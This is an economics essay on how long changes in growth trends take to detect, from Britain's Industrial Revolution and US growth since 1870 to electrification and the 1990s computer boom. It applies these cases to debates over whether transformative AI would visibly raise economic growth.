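People in particular trades and places noticed much sooner. Machine-spun yarn at first made hand weaving more profitable, and Crafts reports that handloom weavers' pay rose from 75 pence a week in 1770 to 276 in 1805. Then power looms spread, and pay fell back to 75 pence by 1830. The number of handloom weavers rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820, then fell to 43,000 in 1850. In the "Captain Swing" riots of 1830 to 1832, farm labourers attacked the threshing machines that had taken their winter work.

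Production and trade records also showed unusual changes. According to Harley's account of Deane and Cole's figures, textile output grew by a third between 1770 and 1800 and then about sixfold by 1840. Broadberry and van Leeuwen find that mining, mostly of coal, grew faster than manufacturing as a whole. The price of British exports relative to imports fell by 44% between 1801 and 1840, partly because cotton goods became much cheaper. Preston and Blackburn, two Lancashire cotton towns, each grew about tenfold during the nineteenth century.

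Patent counts were more confusing. Half of the patents from 1702 to 1841 that historians later ranked as most important dated from before 1795, but half of all patents in that period came after 1823. Someone counting patents would have placed the great age of invention in the 1820s and 1830s, well after many of the most important inventions.

### Missing data or a weak signal

Nobody calculated GDP in 1800, so missing data could explain why the Industrial Revolution was recognized late. We can use Crafts's estimates to test that explanation by asking what a complete set of accounts would have shown.

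| Year | Output per worker (1770 = 100) | Real earnings (1770 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100 | 100 |
| 1780 | 104 | 105 |
| 1790 | 104 | 109 |
| 1800 | 114 | 109 |
| 1810 | 119 | 110 |
| 1820 | 116 | 112 |
| 1830 | 125 | 114 |
| 1840 | 144 | 127 |
| 1850 | 154 | 149 |

A minister who received these figures in 1820 would have seen that output per worker had risen by 16% in fifty years but fallen in the last ten. Annual figures would have made the trend even harder to see, because Broadberry and van Leeuwen's GDP series has a cyclical peak about every three years between 1761 and 1830. Better data would have done little to reveal faster growth per worker before the 1830s. The change was much easier to see by 1840, because output per worker had risen by 15% in a decade.

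Total GDP gave an earlier sign, with growth rising from 0.6% a year before 1760 to 1.5% after 1780. But much of that increase came from population growth, which rose from about 0.3% a year before 1760 to 1.0% between 1780 and 1801, and to 1.4% after that. A sceptic could therefore have said that Britain's economy was growing faster only because its population was.

The sceptic would then have had to explain why wages weren't falling. Crafts cites models in which the pre-industrial economy could support population growth of just under 0.5% a year without lower wages. By 1820 Britain had about 35% more people than that rate would have produced, which should have cut real wages by about a quarter. Instead they rose slightly. So someone applying Malthus's theory to wage and population figures might have noticed that something had changed while output per worker still looked ordinary. But this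 required a model of what would otherwise have happened, and the available models were crude.

The records that did exist could also have led people to overestimate growth. Officials had long recorded trade and excise revenue, and a clerk in 1800 who combined them as Deane and Cole later did would have found a boom. He would have been right that growth was rising but would have overestimated the increase. Incomplete data can exaggerate a transformation when the fast-growing parts of the economy are the easiest to count.

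Even someone who read the growth figures correctly would have had to wait to learn whether the improvement would last. In earlier golden ages, incomes rose for generations and then fell back. Bouscasse and colleagues find that modest productivity growth could keep wages well above their old level for centuries before population caught up. Crafts, following the historian Joel Mokyr, thinks the Industrial Revolution differed because innovation did not run into diminishing returns and fade.

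### The delay ended

The main objection to using Britain as an example of hidden transformation is that its growth rate did rise permanently. Output per person grew by 1.2% a year from 1830 to 1870, about four times the rate before 1760. Crafts estimates that TFP growth rose from 0.3% a year in 1770–1800 to between 0.6% and 0.8% in 1830–1860. Seventy years after the patents of 1769, the change would have been visible in the growth figures. Britain therefore supports the claim that the start of a transformation can stay hidden, but not Karpathy's stronger claim that a whole transformation can.

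A short exchange in The New Atlantis quotes the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who argues that the "Singularity" of science fiction has already happened, in the long nineteenth century that ended in 1918. The reply is that a Singularity people can fail to notice, or can argue about afterwards, isn't the one its believers hope for. That is a reasonable point about explosive growth, but it applies less well to transformative AI as Karnofsky defines it, because his standard is the Industrial Revolution, whose growth rates historians are still revising.

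Britain's seventy-year delay is a poor guide to how long AI would take to affect growth. Crafts attributes the delay to primitive science, small markets, expensive patents and the slow fall in the price of steam power, and computers have become cheaper far faster than steam power did. The small size of the eventual rise in growth may matter more for the comparison. Growth per person rose by about 0.9 percentage points between the early eighteenth century and the mid-nineteenth. That is less than the recent slowdown in US labour productivity growth, which few people would consider revolutionary.

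## The United States since 1870: two per cent a year through every new technology

Growth in the United States also accelerated, but before the usual chart of American growth begins. Gallman and Rhode, in *Capital and American Economic Growth, 1774–1980*, place the country's move to sustained growth in income per person between 1774 and 1860. The 2% line starts in 1870, when growth had already reached roughly its modern rate. How much we can learn from it about AI depends on how accurate the figures are and why growth stayed so steady.

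### The figures behind the chart

*The Facts of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2015) combines official US Bureau of Economic Analysis accounts from 1929 onward with Maddison's estimates for earlier years. In 2009 dollars, US income per person rose from around $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014.

Economists had to reconstruct US national product before 1929 from records that officials had collected for other purposes. According to Rhode and Sutch's *Estimates of National Product Before 1929*, the best of these are the federal censuses of farming and manufacturing, which recorded a full year's output once a decade. Simon Kuznets, who pioneered the modern estimates, and his student Robert Gallman used the census years as fixed points and filled the gaps with less complete annual data. Neither trusted the resulting figures for individual years. Kuznets published only ten-year averages for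 the period before 1889, and Gallman never published his annual figures, though he sent them to colleagues with warnings.

Others used the annual figures anyway to study whether booms and slumps had become milder. Christina Romer argued that the figures exaggerate the early swings, because Kuznets in effect assumed that services rose and fell as much as the production of goods. Nathan Balke and Robert Gordon added data on trade, transport and building, and found swings about as large as in the older series. This dispute hardly affects the long-run growth rate, which Rhode and Sutch put at about 1.7% a year for 1869–1929. But the annual figures could not reliably show whether growth was half a percentage point higher throughout the 1880s.

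### How straight the line is

Jones measures growth mostly between the peaks of business cycles, so that a slump at one end doesn't distort the average.

| Period | Growth in income per person, per year |
|---|---|
| 1870–1929 | 1.76% |
| 1929–2007 | 2.23% |
| 1950–1973 | 2.50% |
| 1973–1995 | 1.82% |
| 1995–2001 | 2.55% |
| 2001–2007 | 1.72% |

For more recent years, Motahar (2025), in *U.S. Economic Growth*, a set of course notes, calculates 1.21% a year from 2007 to 2025.

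The largest departure from the trend was the Great Depression, when income per person fell by nearly 20% in four years. Income had passed its old peak by 1939, and the war then pushed growth far above normal. Crestmont Research (2025), an investment research firm, puts growth per person at 0.2% a year in the 1930s and 4.2% in the 1940s, an average of 2.2%. Figures for single decades are not very reliable, though. Crestmont's figure for the 1950s is 2.4%, while Motahar's for 1951–1960 is 1.8%, probably because it leaves out 1950, a boom year.

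In 1995 Jones tested the line by imagining an economist in 1929 who fitted a straight trend to income per person since 1880 and projected it to 1987. The projection missed by only about 5%. On the newer figures in the table, however, actual income in 1987 was more than a third higher than growth of 1.76% a year from 1929 would have produced. The two exercises use slightly different methods, but revisions to the data probably explain much of the gap. Fernald and Jones (2014) note in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* that growth after 1929 looks faster partly because statisticians use better price indexes for those years and count some intellectual investments as output. So it is hard to tell how much of the rise from 1.76% to 2.23% is real.

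Formal tests haven't settled how stable the trend is either. Pierre Perron argued in 1989 that most American economic series return to a steady trend after a shock, if one allows for a one-off drop in 1929 and, in the postwar data, slower growth after 1973. Eric Zivot and Donald Andrews objected in 1992 that he had chosen those dates after looking at the data. When they made selecting the date part of the test, the evidence for a stable trend weakened for several of the series.

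A small calculation shows why such tests struggle with gradual changes. Suppose annual growth varies around its average with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and each year's luck is independent of the last. After 130 years at an average of 2%, the underlying rate rises to 2.5%. Twenty years later, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

2 × √(1/20 + 1/130) ≈ 0.48 percentage points

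which is almost as large as the change itself. For the expected difference to reach two standard errors, a common threshold, would take about 126 years. If growth rose to 4% instead, it would take a little over four. (Detection would be quicker if income tends to return to its trend line, because a lasting gap from the old line would then be evidence too.)

Income per person has also grown more steadily than productivity. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), Gordon finds that output per hour grew by 2.8% a year from 1920 to 1970 and by 1.6% from 1970 to 2014. Growth in income per person slowed by much less, from 2.4% to 1.8%, because hours worked per person fell in the first period and rose slightly in the second. He also finds that TFP grew only about a third as fast after 1970 as in the previous fifty years. Jones finds a similar pattern in private business since 1948. His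 measure of TFP, which includes the extra capital that better technology leads firms to install, grew by 3.2% a year from 1948 to 1973 and by 0.8% from 1973 to 1990, a fourfold difference that appears on the chart as a slight bend.

### What a ratio scale hides

Growth of 2% a year for 150 years multiplies income per person by 1.02¹⁵⁰, or about 19.5. If growth had been 2.5% in the last twenty of those years, income at the end would be about 10% higher, since (1.025/1.02)²⁰ is about 1.10. On an income of $50,000, that is an extra $5,000 a year.

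On a ratio scale, height is proportional to the logarithm of income. The full rise is ln 19.5, or 2.97, and the extra 10% adds 0.098, so the end of the line moves up by about 3% of the chart's height, or 5 millimetres on a chart 15 centimetres tall.

| Growth in the last 20 years | Income compared with steady 2% | Extra height on the chart |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1.10 times | 3% |
| 3% | 1.22 times | 7% |
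| 4% | 1.47 times | 13% |
| 10% | 4.5 times | 51% |

The Depression's 20% fall takes up about 7.5% of the chart's height and is easy to see, partly because it was so fast. Slow changes of a similar size are easier to overlook. In an argument over whether American growth had slowed, Mother Jones (2011) relayed this complaint about a century-long chart and replied with decade averages.

The recent slowdown is a real example. If income per person had grown by 2% a year since 2007, instead of Motahar's figure of 1.21%, it would now be about 15% higher. That is a large difference in American living standards, but it takes up less than 5% of this chart's height.

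### Electricity

Thomas Edison opened his Pearl Street power station in New York in 1882. Twenty-five years later, 8% of American households had electricity, according to Schmidt's *The System Builders*. The share reached 35% in 1920 and 80% in 1941. Factories also adopted electricity slowly. The economic historian Paul David reported in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric motors supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power in 1899 and took another twenty years to reach about half.

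David attributed the delay to factories being designed for steam. One large engine turned a long iron shaft under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Owners built factories several storeys high to keep machines close to the engine, and the whole system had to turn even if only a few machines were working. When they first bought electric motors, many firms used them to turn the same shafts and belts, which saved some power but left the work much as before.

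The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. A firm could then build a lighter, single-storey factory, arrange machines in the order of the work, and repair one without stopping the rest. But few owners would tear down a factory that still made money, especially while electricity was expensive, and architects and engineers had to learn how to design the new factories. By David's account, annual TFP growth in manufacturing was about 5 percentage points higher in the 1920s than in the 1910s, and the spread of electric motors statistically accounted for about half of that increase.

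This was about forty years after Pearl Street, and even then the national growth figures barely changed. If manufacturing made up a quarter of the economy, a 5-point increase there would have added 1.25 points to national growth, other things equal. In Crestmont Research's figures, growth per person rose from 1.4% a year in the 1910s to 1.9% in the 1920s, before the Depression began. An economist visiting factories in 1930 could have seen that electricity had transformed them, but would have found nothing remarkable in the growth of income per person since 1900.

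Gordon credits much of the fast growth between 1920 and 1970 to electricity and the internal combustion engine. If he is right, these inventions raised growth by perhaps half a percentage point for fifty years, starting decades after they were invented. The war, rising education and the revisions to price indexes complicate that reading, but the timing fits David's account of the factories.

### Inventions that keep growth from falling

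Growth fell back after 1970, as one would expect if each invention eventually runs out of new uses. Jones told his San Francisco audience that an economy with only the steam engine, or only electricity, would soon have met diminishing returns. In slides from May 2026, he suggests that the great ideas of the past 150 years may have kept growth from slowing. In what he calls the pessimistic view, AI could be the latest of these ideas and hold growth at 2% for a while longer.

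In his *Journal of Economic Perspectives* article, quoted in Conversable Economist (2026), he writes that many of these inventions also automated part of research, for example through better scientific instruments. Growth stayed near 2% even though inventors kept getting better tools.

Nobody can observe how fast the economy would have grown without electricity, but there is evidence that keeping growth steady has taken more and more effort. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as the product of two numbers:

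growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If growth is constant while the number of researchers rises, each researcher must be contributing less. The best-known example in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity in chips has fallen by the same factor. Warsh's *The great productivity stagnation* reports the paper's estimate that research productivity in the American economy as a whole halves every 13 years, which means research effort has to double in that time to keep growth constant.

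These industry studies answered a doubt about the straight line. Jones had earlier relied on national figures alone, which showed a rise in the number of researchers but not in growth. In Marginal Revolution's *A Very Depressing Paper on the Great Stagnation* (2016), the blogger recalled wondering whether something peculiar to the United States was offsetting the effect of extra research, since world growth was rising. He found the same decline in research productivity across separate industries much harder to explain away.

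Fernald and Jones ask which sources of growth can last. They divide the growth of output per hour between 1950 and 2007, about 2% a year, into four parts:

| Source | Contribution per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| More capital relative to output | about 0 | about 0 |
| Education and other worker skills | 0.4 points | 20% |
| A rising share of workers in research | 1.2 points | 58% |
| A growing population | 0.4 points | 21% |

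Since education levels and the share of people in research can't rise forever, only the growth that comes from a rising population can continue indefinitely, and falling birth rates threaten that too. So steady 2% growth could hide a long-run rate of 0.4%.

The split between research and other causes depends on a model in which new ideas each year equal β*RA*^φ, where *R* is the number of researchers, *A* is the stock of existing ideas, β is a constant, and φ measures whether earlier ideas help or hinder the discovery of new ones. The stock of ideas grew by 1.61% a year while the number of researchers grew by 4.2%. Fernald and Jones attribute all growth in ideas to research and choose φ to fit these two numbers. The result is about −1.6, which means that ideas get harder to find as they accumulate. Because they don't measure the effect of research separately, its share includes the effect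 of anything else that raised productivity.

Under this model, if the number of researchers stopped growing, the contribution of new ideas to growth would fall from 1.61% a year to half of that after about 24 years, and to a third after about 47. Some slowdown of this kind may have begun. A Cato Institute book on slowing growth reports two forecasts from the early 2010s, which imply growth per person of about 1.0% a year for 2012–2022 and about 1.4% in the long term. Motahar's figure for 2011–2020 is 1.2%, although the pandemic year pulls it down.

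A growing number of researchers could have kept growth steady through thousands of small improvements, without any particular invention being decisive. Fernald and Jones also allow for the possibility that general purpose technologies bring waves of easier discoveries, with harder periods between them. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Tonetti calculate what would have happened in private business if machines had kept improving but had taken over no further tasks after 1950. In their model, 87% of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 disappears. The figure is only as reliable as the model, but it illustrates how a technology can account for most of growth without ever raising the growth rate.

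### Britain, the world and the years before 1870

Growth was less regular in other countries. Jones uses the United States as a stand-in for the technological frontier, meaning the richest economies of the day. But Britain was still substantially richer early in the twentieth century, and Fernald and Jones estimate that the United States overtook it some time before 1929. Part of early American growth may therefore have come from catching up with Britain. If so, the frontier at first grew more slowly than the United States did, and sped up later.

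Maddison estimates that British income per person grew by about 1% a year from 1870 to 1913 and by about 2.4% from 1950 to 1973. For Western Europe and the United States together, Jones reports growth of 0.15% a year from 1500 to 1820, 1.24% from 1820 to 1900 and 1.94% from 1900 to 2006. Some of the later European growth was recovery from war and imitation of American methods, so it overstates how much growth at the technological frontier accelerated. Even so, Britain's record gives less reason than the American one to treat 2% a year as a law.

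The American line can't extend far back either. Projecting growth of 1.7% backwards from $3,000 in 1870 would give an income of about $170 in 1700, far too little to live on. Rhode and Sutch explain that Raymond Goldsmith used similar reasoning in 1959 to infer that American growth must have accelerated not long before 1839. The economist W. W. Rostow thought it had jumped abruptly in the 1840s because of the railways. Paul David then reconstructed output back to 1800 from numbers of workers and harvests, and found no visible effect of the railways on the national total. Rhode and Sutch think the railways probably helped to keep growth going afterwards, much as Jones thinks later inventions did.

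Steady growth in the past also doesn't guarantee steady growth in the future. Fernald and Jones point to Japan, where income per person reached 86% of the American level in 1995 but had dropped to 75% by the time they wrote. According to standard theory, Japan should have recovered from its financial crisis, as the United States did from the Depression.

### Two conclusions from the same line

Clancy and Besiroglu both accept the American record but disagree about what it implies for AI that can do most or all human tasks. Clancy explains the record with a model from Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In the model, inventors must complete many tasks to produce enough new technology for 2% growth, and they can't skip any. Each task takes 1% more hours every year because innovation gets harder. But machines take over 1% of the tasks each year, and the people who did them move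 to the remaining tasks, so each has about 1% more workers. The two effects cancel, and growth stays at 2% while automation continues.

Growth rises in this model if machines take over every task, or if automation speeds up. Suppose machines took over 5% of the remaining tasks each year while innovation still got harder by 1% a year. Growth would reach about 3% after ten years and 4.6% after twenty. It would rise gradually even though automation had sped up abruptly.

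Clancy thinks history is evidence against a sudden change in that pace. Machines replaced dockworkers, assembly-line workers and human calculators, and firms could in principle have built as many machines as they liked. As wages rose, firms had more and more reason to automate the remaining work, and they spent more on research, but growth stayed at 2%. He adds that computing power for training AI had increased about 100-million-fold in the decade before their 2023 debate, and economic growth had not yet accelerated.

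Besiroglu replies that earlier automation, such as electrification, took over small pieces of production and forced expensive changes on everything around them. AI that could do whatever a person can might take over many tasks at once and fit into jobs designed for people. He argues that even if a quarter of tasks stayed out of reach, automating the rest could raise output ten- to a hundredfold, because firms could keep adding computers. He thinks growth would be explosive if most of this automation happened within a few decades, but might not be if the transition took a century.

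The obstacles that Clancy lists, from professional licences to clinical trials, could slow AI's effect on growth as multi-storey factories slowed electricity's. A law firm may be able to use AI without a new building, but a drug company still has to test its products on patients. Besiroglu expects companies to run more experiments in parallel and governments to relax rules once the gains are large enough. The American record can't show whether this would happen, because past inventions never offered such large gains for removing the obstacles.

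Many experts are divided in the same way. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues find in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that forecasters disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive.

Predicting from the historical trend that AI will leave growth near 2% requires assuming that AI will take over tasks at roughly the historical pace and that its contribution will do little more than replace fading sources of growth. That contribution could still be very large. If Fernald and Jones are right that only 0.4 points of growth can last, AI would eventually have to supply as much as 1.6 points a year to keep growth at 2%.

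The opposite conclusion, that AI could transform the economy without showing in the growth figures, requires the same balance between new and fading sources of growth to last as long as the transformation stays hidden. That is plausible for AI that takes over only some tasks, but not for Besiroglu's scenario, in which ten years of growth at 20% would add more than half the chart's original height.

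The two conclusions also conflict. If electricity transformed American life without changing the growth trend, then steady growth is compatible with a transformation and can't be used to show that AI's effects will be small.

Investors have used the chart too. In a Reuters column carried by Zawya, Mike Dolan reports that strategists at the asset manager BlackRock consider a break from the 2% trend "a tall order" but conceivable, because AI has "the potential to innovate the process of innovation". Jones's point about scientific instruments weakens this argument, since earlier inventions improved research too. In Clancy's model, AI would be different if it raised the share of research tasks that machines take over each year. Growth would take years to reflect that rise, so one would have to look for it in laboratories and companies.

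## Computers and productivity, 1987 to 2004: how long a change in trend goes unnoticed

Growth in American output per hour roughly doubled in the mid-1990s. The Federal Reserve, government economists and private forecasters were estimating the trend at the time, using modern statistics. Unlike with Britain's acceleration, we can tell from their surviving estimates when they recognised the change, and most took about four years.

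### Solow's remark and a false alarm

Robert Solow made his remark about computers in *We'd Better Watch Out* (Solow, 1987), a review of a book on American manufacturing by Stephen Cohen and John Zysman. Cohen and Zysman believed that programmable automation had revolutionised factories. They added that they did not need to show a break in productivity growth, since any break would depend on how well firms used the technology. Solow called this a cop-out. He wrote that everyone felt they had lived through a technological revolution, yet productivity growth had slowed everywhere, even in Japan. His complaint applies to anyone who claims that a transformation is happening and says in advance that it need not show up in the data.

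One reply was that computers were not yet common enough to affect output much. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett 1999) lists their small share of the capital stock among the common explanations. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Syverson 2022), a set of slides, puts computers at about 5% of business equipment by the late 1980s and half that ten years earlier. Computers could therefore add little to growth at first, for the same reason that steam engines added little in Britain before 1830.

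Officials at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, were already arguing about computers before Solow's review. *FOMC Learning and Productivity Growth (1985-2003)* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2010) reviews the transcripts of the committee that sets interest rates. In 1983 the committee's staff put trend productivity growth at 1%, rising to between 1.25% and 1.5% the next year, and the chairman, Paul Volcker, called this pessimistic. In 1984 he and the president of the Boston Fed pointed out that firms were mostly buying electronics, which promised large gains. In 1986 another member, Wayne Angell, argued that nobody knew how to measure productivity in services. The staff were right to keep their estimate low, as productivity grew by 1.4% a year over the decade.

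Orders for electronics, stories from companies and doubts about the service statistics were all part of the case for a productivity boom in the 1990s, but the same kinds of evidence had wrongly pointed to a boom in the 1980s.

### Greenspan's judgement

Volcker's successor, Alan Greenspan, told the committee in March 1993 that productivity was picking up substantially and that he suspected the change was "basically real". In the data as revised by 2004, output per hour grew by 0.5% in 1993, 1.3% in 1994 and 0.6% in 1995, so he was about three years early.

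He made a fuller case in December 1995, arguing that companies were reorganising themselves around new equipment and software, a kind of change that happens once in fifty or a hundred years. He said it was hard to find in the productivity figures mainly because "the data are lousy". He offered this as a hypothesis and said nobody would be sure of it for five to ten years.

Two of his staff, Slifman and Corrado (1996), then looked for the fault in the data. *Decomposition of Productivity and Unit Costs* split the official totals by type of business. Corporations had become steadily more productive, but measured output per hour in unincorporated businesses had been falling since the mid-1970s, even though their profits held up. These businesses were mostly partnerships and sole traders, heavily concentrated in services. Firms that became less efficient every year for two decades would have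 gone bankrupt. More likely, statisticians had overstated price increases in services and so understated the volume of output. If productivity had stayed flat in seventeen service industries where the data showed it falling, growth for the whole economy would have been nearly half a percentage point a year higher.

That was good evidence of an error but not of an acceleration. Suppose the official figure is always half a percentage point too low. If true growth rises from 1.7% to 2.7%, the official figure rises from 1.2% to 2.2%, and the increase is just as visible. An error can hide a change in trend only if the error changes at about the same time.

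In 1997 Greenspan reasoned that each hour of work must be producing more, because corporate wages were rising, profits were strong and labour costs per unit of output were flat. The Fed's staff disagreed, and in February of that year they cut their estimate of trend growth from 1.1% to 0.9%. People often say Greenspan saw that the economy could grow faster than the official figures allowed. The American Prospect correctly objects that this account makes no sense, because statisticians who understate productivity also understate output, so the economy was already growing faster than the figures suggested.

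### What the first figures showed

The published data supported the staff's view. In *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004) collected the figures available each January and the trend forecasters expected in each February's Survey of Professional Forecasters.

| Year | Growth in output per hour, first figure | The same year, as revised by 2004 | Forecasters' estimate of the trend, following February |
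|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.1% | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| 1996 | 0.7% | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| 1997 | 1.9% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| 1998 | 2.1% | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| 1999 | 2.8% | 2.7% | 2.4% |
| 2000 | 4.4% | 2.8% | 2.5% |

(Each first figure includes a guess at the final quarter, which the government had not yet published.)

In January 1997, when the acceleration had already begun, official figures showed productivity growth slowing. Within two years, statisticians had raised their estimate of productivity growth for 1996 from 0.7% to 2.5%. But the first figure for 2000 was much too high.

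Late in 1999 the government overhauled the national accounts and began to count software as investment. FRED Blog's *Productivity growth, as seen in 1996* (2026) shows how revisions changed average productivity growth for 1989 to 1995, from 0.89% a year in the September 1996 data to 1.40% in February 2000 and 1.51% in June 2026. Greenspan was therefore right that the official figures were too low. But much of the missing growth had occurred before the boom, so adding it made the later acceleration look smaller.

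In September 1999, Plosser (1999) still described the end of the productivity slowdown as something people strongly believed "in some corners". That was a fair description of the evidence. In the data as of January 1999, productivity growth had averaged 2.0% in 1996–98, compared with 0.9% in 1990–95. The gap was large, but the sample was small, with three years compared against six, and the gap was only about one and a half times its standard error.

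### Computers get the credit, and the boom fades

Once economists accepted the acceleration, they argued about its cause. Firms that made computers raised TFP by producing far more computing power with the same workers and equipment, while firms that bought computers added to capital deepening. Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh, and separately Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, used growth accounting to measure both effects, and in 2000 both pairs attributed much of the acceleration to information technology.

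Robert Gordon was more doubtful. He attributed about half of the acceleration to the business cycle and thought much of the rest was confined to the technology industry itself, according to Kahn and Rich's *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (2006). Stiroh then found that the acceleration had spread to other industries that invested in computers. Solow also changed his mind. He told the New York Times in March 2000, "You can now see computers in the productivity statistics," according to a reader of Yoram's blog post *Solow's computer age quote* who tracked down the quotation.

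Robert Solow's 1987 remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics was out of date within about a decade. According to Kahn and Rich, output per hour grew by close to 3% a year from 1948 to 1973, by 1.5% from 1973 to 1995 and by about 3% from 1996 to 2006. Economists now usually date the end of the boom to 2004, and growth was back to about 1.5% in the 2010s. Nine years of growth at 3% instead of 1.5% left output per hour about 14% higher than it would have been. Growth in income per person rose less, so the computer boom is hard to see on the long-run chart of American growth.

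Economists were also slow to notice the end of the boom. For about a year from mid-2005, Kahn and Rich's statistical model pointed to a return to slow growth, because pay was rising slowly. Then the government revised its pay figures upwards, and by November 2006 the model again indicated that fast growth would continue. Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh, writing some years after the dot-com crash, projected productivity growth of about 2.4% a year for the next decade. *The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* (2016), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, notes how quickly economists moved between opposite views of the long-run rate, and concludes that the trend changes often, is hard to identify in real time, or both.

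### How forecasters learn

Economists were no faster to recognize the productivity slowdown of the 1970s. The White House Council of Economic Advisers put trend productivity growth at 2.8% in 1970, then lowered its estimate to 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979, six years after the date historians now give for the slowdown. Kahn and Rich repeat the common view that the delay had serious consequences, because officials overestimated what the economy could produce, kept interest rates too low and so fed inflation.

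Edge and colleagues found that a very simple rule reproduces how forecasters behaved in both decades:

new estimate = old estimate + λ × (latest growth − old estimate)

This is a Kalman filter, a standard method for separating a slowly moving trend from noise. The weight λ depends on how much the trend usually moves compared with the noise. They set it at 0.115, which is right if the trend's typical yearly movement is about an eighth as large as the noise. A forecaster who expects 1.3% and sees 2.8% raises the estimate by 0.115 × 1.5, or 0.17 percentage points, to about 1.5%.

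If the trend jumps and stays at its new level, this forecaster recognises on average 31% of the change after three years, 46% after five and 71% after ten. In early 2000, real forecasters adjusted their estimates much faster. One more year of 2.8% growth would have raised the rule's estimate by less than 0.2 points, but it rose by 0.5 because statisticians had also revised their data for the previous decade.

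Slow learning can be sensible. A forecaster who gave each new figure twice the weight would have noticed the acceleration sooner, but would also have lowered their estimate of trend growth to 0.8% in early 1997, just after the boom began.

Kahn and Rich tried to shorten the delay by using data on pay and consumption as well as productivity. In standard growth theory, better technology eventually raises output per hour, pay per hour and consumption in the same proportion, so a real change in trend should appear in all three. Their model has a common trend that switches between two growth rates, 2.9% and 1.3%, and it estimates the probability of being in the faster state. When they ran it on the data available each August, that probability rose clearly in 1998, and by 1999 it was almost as high as it would be with full hindsight. Their earlier paper, *Tracking the new economy*, found that productivity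 data alone were not enough to establish the switch.

Two years is a real improvement on four. But Kahn and Rich built the model after the boom, when they already knew that growth had moved between roughly these two rates, and in 2006 it failed to identify the first real slowdown that followed. A model with only two states also cannot show that growth has moved to a new rate.

### Investment that nobody counts

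Noise averages out over a long enough period. But statisticians may miss more growth while an important technology is spreading than at other times, and an error that changes in this way could hide an acceleration. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) call this the productivity J-curve in the paper on which Syverson based his slides.

A hypothetical firm has a hundred workers who produce 100 units a year. It buys new software, and ten of the workers spend a year redesigning how everyone else works. Measured output falls to 90, because statisticians count the software as investment in the national accounts but leave out the redesign. The next year all hundred return to ordinary work and, with the better system, produce 108. Measured productivity therefore falls by 10% and then rises by 20%. If the redesign was worth 10 units, though, the firm's true output in the first year was still 100.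 Part of the 108 in the second year is a return on the redesign, which statisticians mistake for higher productivity because they don't know the asset exists.

For the whole economy, Syverson gives a short version of the correction:

true TFP growth = (1 − η) × measured TFP growth + η × (growth of unmeasured investment − growth of capital)

Here η is unmeasured investment as a share of all output, measured and unmeasured. The formula assumes that the stock of unmeasured assets grows as fast as ordinary capital. If η is 5% and, early on, measured TFP grows by 0.5%, unmeasured investment by 20% and capital by 4%, then true TFP growth is 0.475 + 0.8, or about 1.3%. Later, when firms have finished most of their redesigning, measured TFP growth triples to 1.5%, but unmeasured investment grows by only 2% and capital by 6%, so true growth is almost unchanged at 1.425 − 0.2, or about 1.2%.

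When unmeasured investment and capital grow at the same rate, most of the error disappears. Syverson finds that research and development causes very little distortion for this reason. Each dollar of research spending seems to come with another dollar of uncounted assets, but that spending has grown steadily for decades.

The estimated size of the effect for computers depends on share prices. Earlier work by Brynjolfsson and others found that investors valued a firm at about $12 more for each dollar of computer hardware and software it owned, with a standard error of $4. The extra value presumably reflects assets such as training and new ways of working. This is a clever way to find unrecorded assets, but it would also count stock market overvaluation as hidden investment.

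With this method, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that true TFP was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. This implies that the official figures understated growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates. The J-curve does not explain the slowdown after 2004. Syverson finds that his correction makes the slowdown larger, because the official figures understated growth by even more before it began.

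He roughly estimates that if each dollar of the $1.9 billion spent on AI in Australia in 2022 came with $5 of uncounted investment, true GDP was 0.4% higher than the official figure. An error of that size could matter in an argument about whether growth is 1.5% or 1.9%, and it would grow if AI spending did.

### How many years a test needs

A short calculation gives a rough idea of how long noise can hide a change. Let *d* be the rise in the growth rate and *s* the standard deviation of yearly growth around its trend. An average over *n* years has a standard error of *s*/√*n*. A one-sided test at the 5% level accepts a rise as real if the average is at least 1.645 standard errors above the old trend. To catch a real rise 80% of the time, the test needs the rise to be another 0.84 standard errors bigger, or 2.49 in all. That gives

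*n* ≈ (2.49 × *s* / *d*)²

Edge and colleagues say that the noise in yearly productivity growth is about as large as the shifts of the 1970s and 1990s, which suggests an *s* of 1.5 points. Their revised figures for 1990–2003 give an *s* of 1.1 points if each year is compared with the average for its own side of the break. Kahn and Rich find that quarterly growth, expressed as an annual rate, has a standard deviation of nearly 4 points. If each quarter's noise were independent, *s* for a full year would be about 2 points.

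| Rise in growth | Years needed if *s* = 1.1 | *s* = 1.5 | *s* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 30 | 56 | 99 |
| 1 point | 7.5 | 14 | 25 |
| 1.5 points | 3.3 | 6.2 | 11 |
| 3 points | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 5 points | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The rise in the 1990s was about 1.5 points, so forecasters who took four years did about as well as one could expect.

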